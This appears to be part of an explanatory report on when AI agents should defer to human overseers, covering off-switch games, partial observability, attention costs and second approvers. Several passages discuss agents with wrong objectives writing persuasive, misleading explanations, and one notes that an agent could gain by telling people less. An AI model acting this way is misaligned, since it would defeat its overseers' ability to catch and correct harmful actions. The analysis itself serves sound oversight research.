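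Later work keeps the trade-off between the robot's uncertainty and the human's reliability. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes it as a fine balance, since a robot that is too sure of what an irrational human wants has less reason to allow a shutdown. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human first communicates a preference, and the robot uses it to estimate the human's utilities. If the human is boundedly rational, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain.

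Designers can't solve the problem by making an agent as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it wait more but reduced its value, and the loss grew with the number of actions it could choose from. Similarly, in the running example, a company that sets p at 20% for an agent whose real p is 1% loses 0.8 units on every proposal.

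### Deferring to a human who knows less

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* gives each side only part of the picture. In its main example, a user wants to delete some files, and an agent obtains code for the job. The user's operating system is equally likely to be old or new, and only the user knows which. The code is equally likely to suit either system, and only the agent knows which. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it has a payoff of 0:

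| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | 5 |

If the agent always asks, the user's best reply is to allow the code only on the new system, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75 if the agent runs old-system code without asking and asks only about new-system code. The user can then infer that any code the agent asks about is new-system code.

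An explanation changes when the agent should defer. If the agent reports the type of code and the user understands, the user allows exactly the two good combinations, for an average of 2. The paper proves that always deferring is optimal whenever the agent can communicate everything it observes. A real explanation will fall short of that. Always asking is worth 1 with no explanation and 2 with a perfect one, so the explanation needs a share of at least 0.75 for always asking to match the 1.75. To reach that share, the user can misread the type of code at most once in 14 times.

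The example also shows that the actions an agent asks about are not a random sample of its actions. If the agent handles routine changes alone, the overseer sees a different mix of proposals than in an experiment that covers all of them. The company should therefore measure the share on the kinds of proposals that the agent will refer.

An AI agent may defer less when the human is better informed. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the agent always asks a user who knows only the first digit of the version number. When the user knows the full number, the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but the agent runs one type of code without asking. Humans who ignore what a request reveals about the agent's knowledge can do worse with more information. In that case, an agent that chose what to tell them could gain by telling them less.

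The human and the agent have the same payoffs in this model, so the agent's objective is never wrong, and its only reason to defer is what the human knows. The model is most useful for the part of the calculation where p is zero. It also assumes that the human is fully rational and that asking them doesn't reduce the payoff.

### Deferring to a mentor

When the agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* defers, a mentor chooses the action instead of approving one, so the agent doesn't need to explain anything. The agent adds models of the world to a set, most probable first, until the set covers a fixed fraction of its belief, such as 95%. It then looks for the plan with the best worst case across those models. To decide whether to defer, it draws one model of the world and one of the mentor at random, according to its beliefs, and uses them to estimate the value the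 mentor would achieve. It defers if this estimate exceeds its plan's worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if that worst-case value is zero, the lowest possible.

We can treat the two objectives in the running example as two models of the world. With p = 4%, the right objective alone covers 96% of the belief, so a 95% pessimistic agent ignores the other and acts. With p = 10%, it has to consider both. Acting then has a worst case of −14, so the agent would rather refuse, and it defers to the mentor if the mentor's expected payoff is far enough above 0. The agent stops acting at p = 5%, which matches the earlier break-even only because we chose 95%. This threshold would stay at 5% even if a wrong objective did ten times the damage.

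The theory assumes almost nothing about the mentor's information. It guarantees that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor and the probability of asking falls to zero. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will also probably never be the first to cause a given kind of event, even one that its designers could not describe in advance. But the calculation is intractable except with very simple sets of models.

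The share would matter if the mentor only approved the agent's plans, because the agent would then need VE instead of the mentor's own performance. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter point out in their paper that a monitoring mentor may not recognise a dangerous sequence of actions that they would never carry out themselves. An engineer might approve a harmful script that they would never write, and the explanation has to prevent that approval.

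### What the overseer's attention costs

If reviewing a proposal takes time worth c units, the simple break-even chance becomes (6 − VE + c)/20. Reviewers typically spent 33 seconds with the display by Hossain and colleagues. If the unit is an hour of engineers' time, those 33 seconds are worth 0.009 units, which hardly changes the break-even chance of 5%.

The same review is not worth the time when little is at stake. Suppose the agent works on a test server where every payoff is a hundredth as large. At p = 10%, deferring gains 0.01 hours, or 36 seconds, and the review takes 33 seconds. If the interruption adds another minute, deferring takes more time than it saves, although the share is still 0.81.

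The larger drawback of deferring may be that each request makes the overseer less attentive to the next, as Anthropic's results suggest. If the overseer can carefully review only 20 of the day's 100 proposals, the agent should defer on the 20 where deferring gains the most.

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) includes a direct penalty for using the human's attention. At each step, the agent either acts or asks, and the human either trusts or oversees. The human can replace the agent's action only if the agent asks and the human oversees. In the main version, the agent and the human receive the same reward, which falls when an unsafe action goes ahead and falls slightly with each request and each act of oversight.

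In a grid world with patches of lava, an unsafe step carries a penalty of 50, and asking and overseeing carry penalties of 0.1 each. If oversight always works, and leaving aside effects on later steps, it is worth the combined penalty of 0.2 when the chance of an unsafe step exceeds 0.4%. The simulated human recognises danger but doesn't know the route, so it picks a safe move at random. Unsafe steps still fell from about 15% to zero during training, while asking and overseeing settled at 28% of steps. In a second test, two language models played the agent and the human on office-style tasks. The agent asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones. Overman and Bayati leave tests with real people to future work.

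An estimate of how well the overseer decides would replace the assumption that oversight works. If overseers stopped only 13.6% of unsafe steps, as Anthropic's testers did, the break-even chance in the grid world would rise from 0.4% to 2.9%. Overman and Bayati also prove that if each correction loses at most ε compared with the agent's own plan, the total loss is at most ε/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor for future rewards. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 100ε. The residual loss is a natural first estimate of ε, but it is an average and ε is a maximum, so the true bound would be higher.

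### Asking a second person or refusing

A company could require two people to approve each change. If the agent is honest and both people read its explanation and make independent errors, they approve 64% of harmless and 0.25% of harmful proposals. The payoff falls from 5.0 to 4.45 because the loss from rejecting more harmless changes outweighs the gain from stopping more harmful ones. With the persuasive agent, the second approval raises the payoff from −6.8 to −2.7. But two people who read the same persuasive text will probably make the same mistake, so the second person should check the records without reading the agent's explanation.

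A second opinion is worth more on doubtful cases. In the earlier example with stated probabilities, the overseer put the risk at 15% for 80 of every 1,000 proposals and refused them all, although 70 were harmless. Suppose a colleague who knows the live system approves 63 of those 70 and 2 of the 10 harmful ones. That adds 550 units, or 0.55 per proposal overall. If each consultation takes half an hour, the time spent reduces this gain by 40 units in total. A longer explanation that included the omitted evidence would add at most 0.4 per proposal, even if the overseer used all of it, and someone would have to read one for each of the 1,000 proposals.

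Refusing everything is worth 0 whatever the agent's objective. With one overseer and an agent that turns persuasive when its objective is wrong, the best policy depends on p:

| Chance of a wrong objective | Best policy | Expected payoff at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Below 12% | act alone | 4.8 |
| 12% to 42% | explain and defer | 1.8 |
| Above 42% | refuse | 0 |

Even if the honest agent's explanations improved enough to raise VE to 6, the upper limit would rise only from 42% to 47%, because at that point most of the expected loss comes from persuasive explanations. The company would gain more from helping the overseer notice misleading explanations.

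Sometimes no one is free to review a proposal, and the agent must either act or refuse. Acting is worth 6 − 20p, so with these payoffs the agent should refuse when p is above 30%. The limit should be lower if the change can wait until morning, because refusing then loses only the value of a few hours' delay instead of the whole 10 units.
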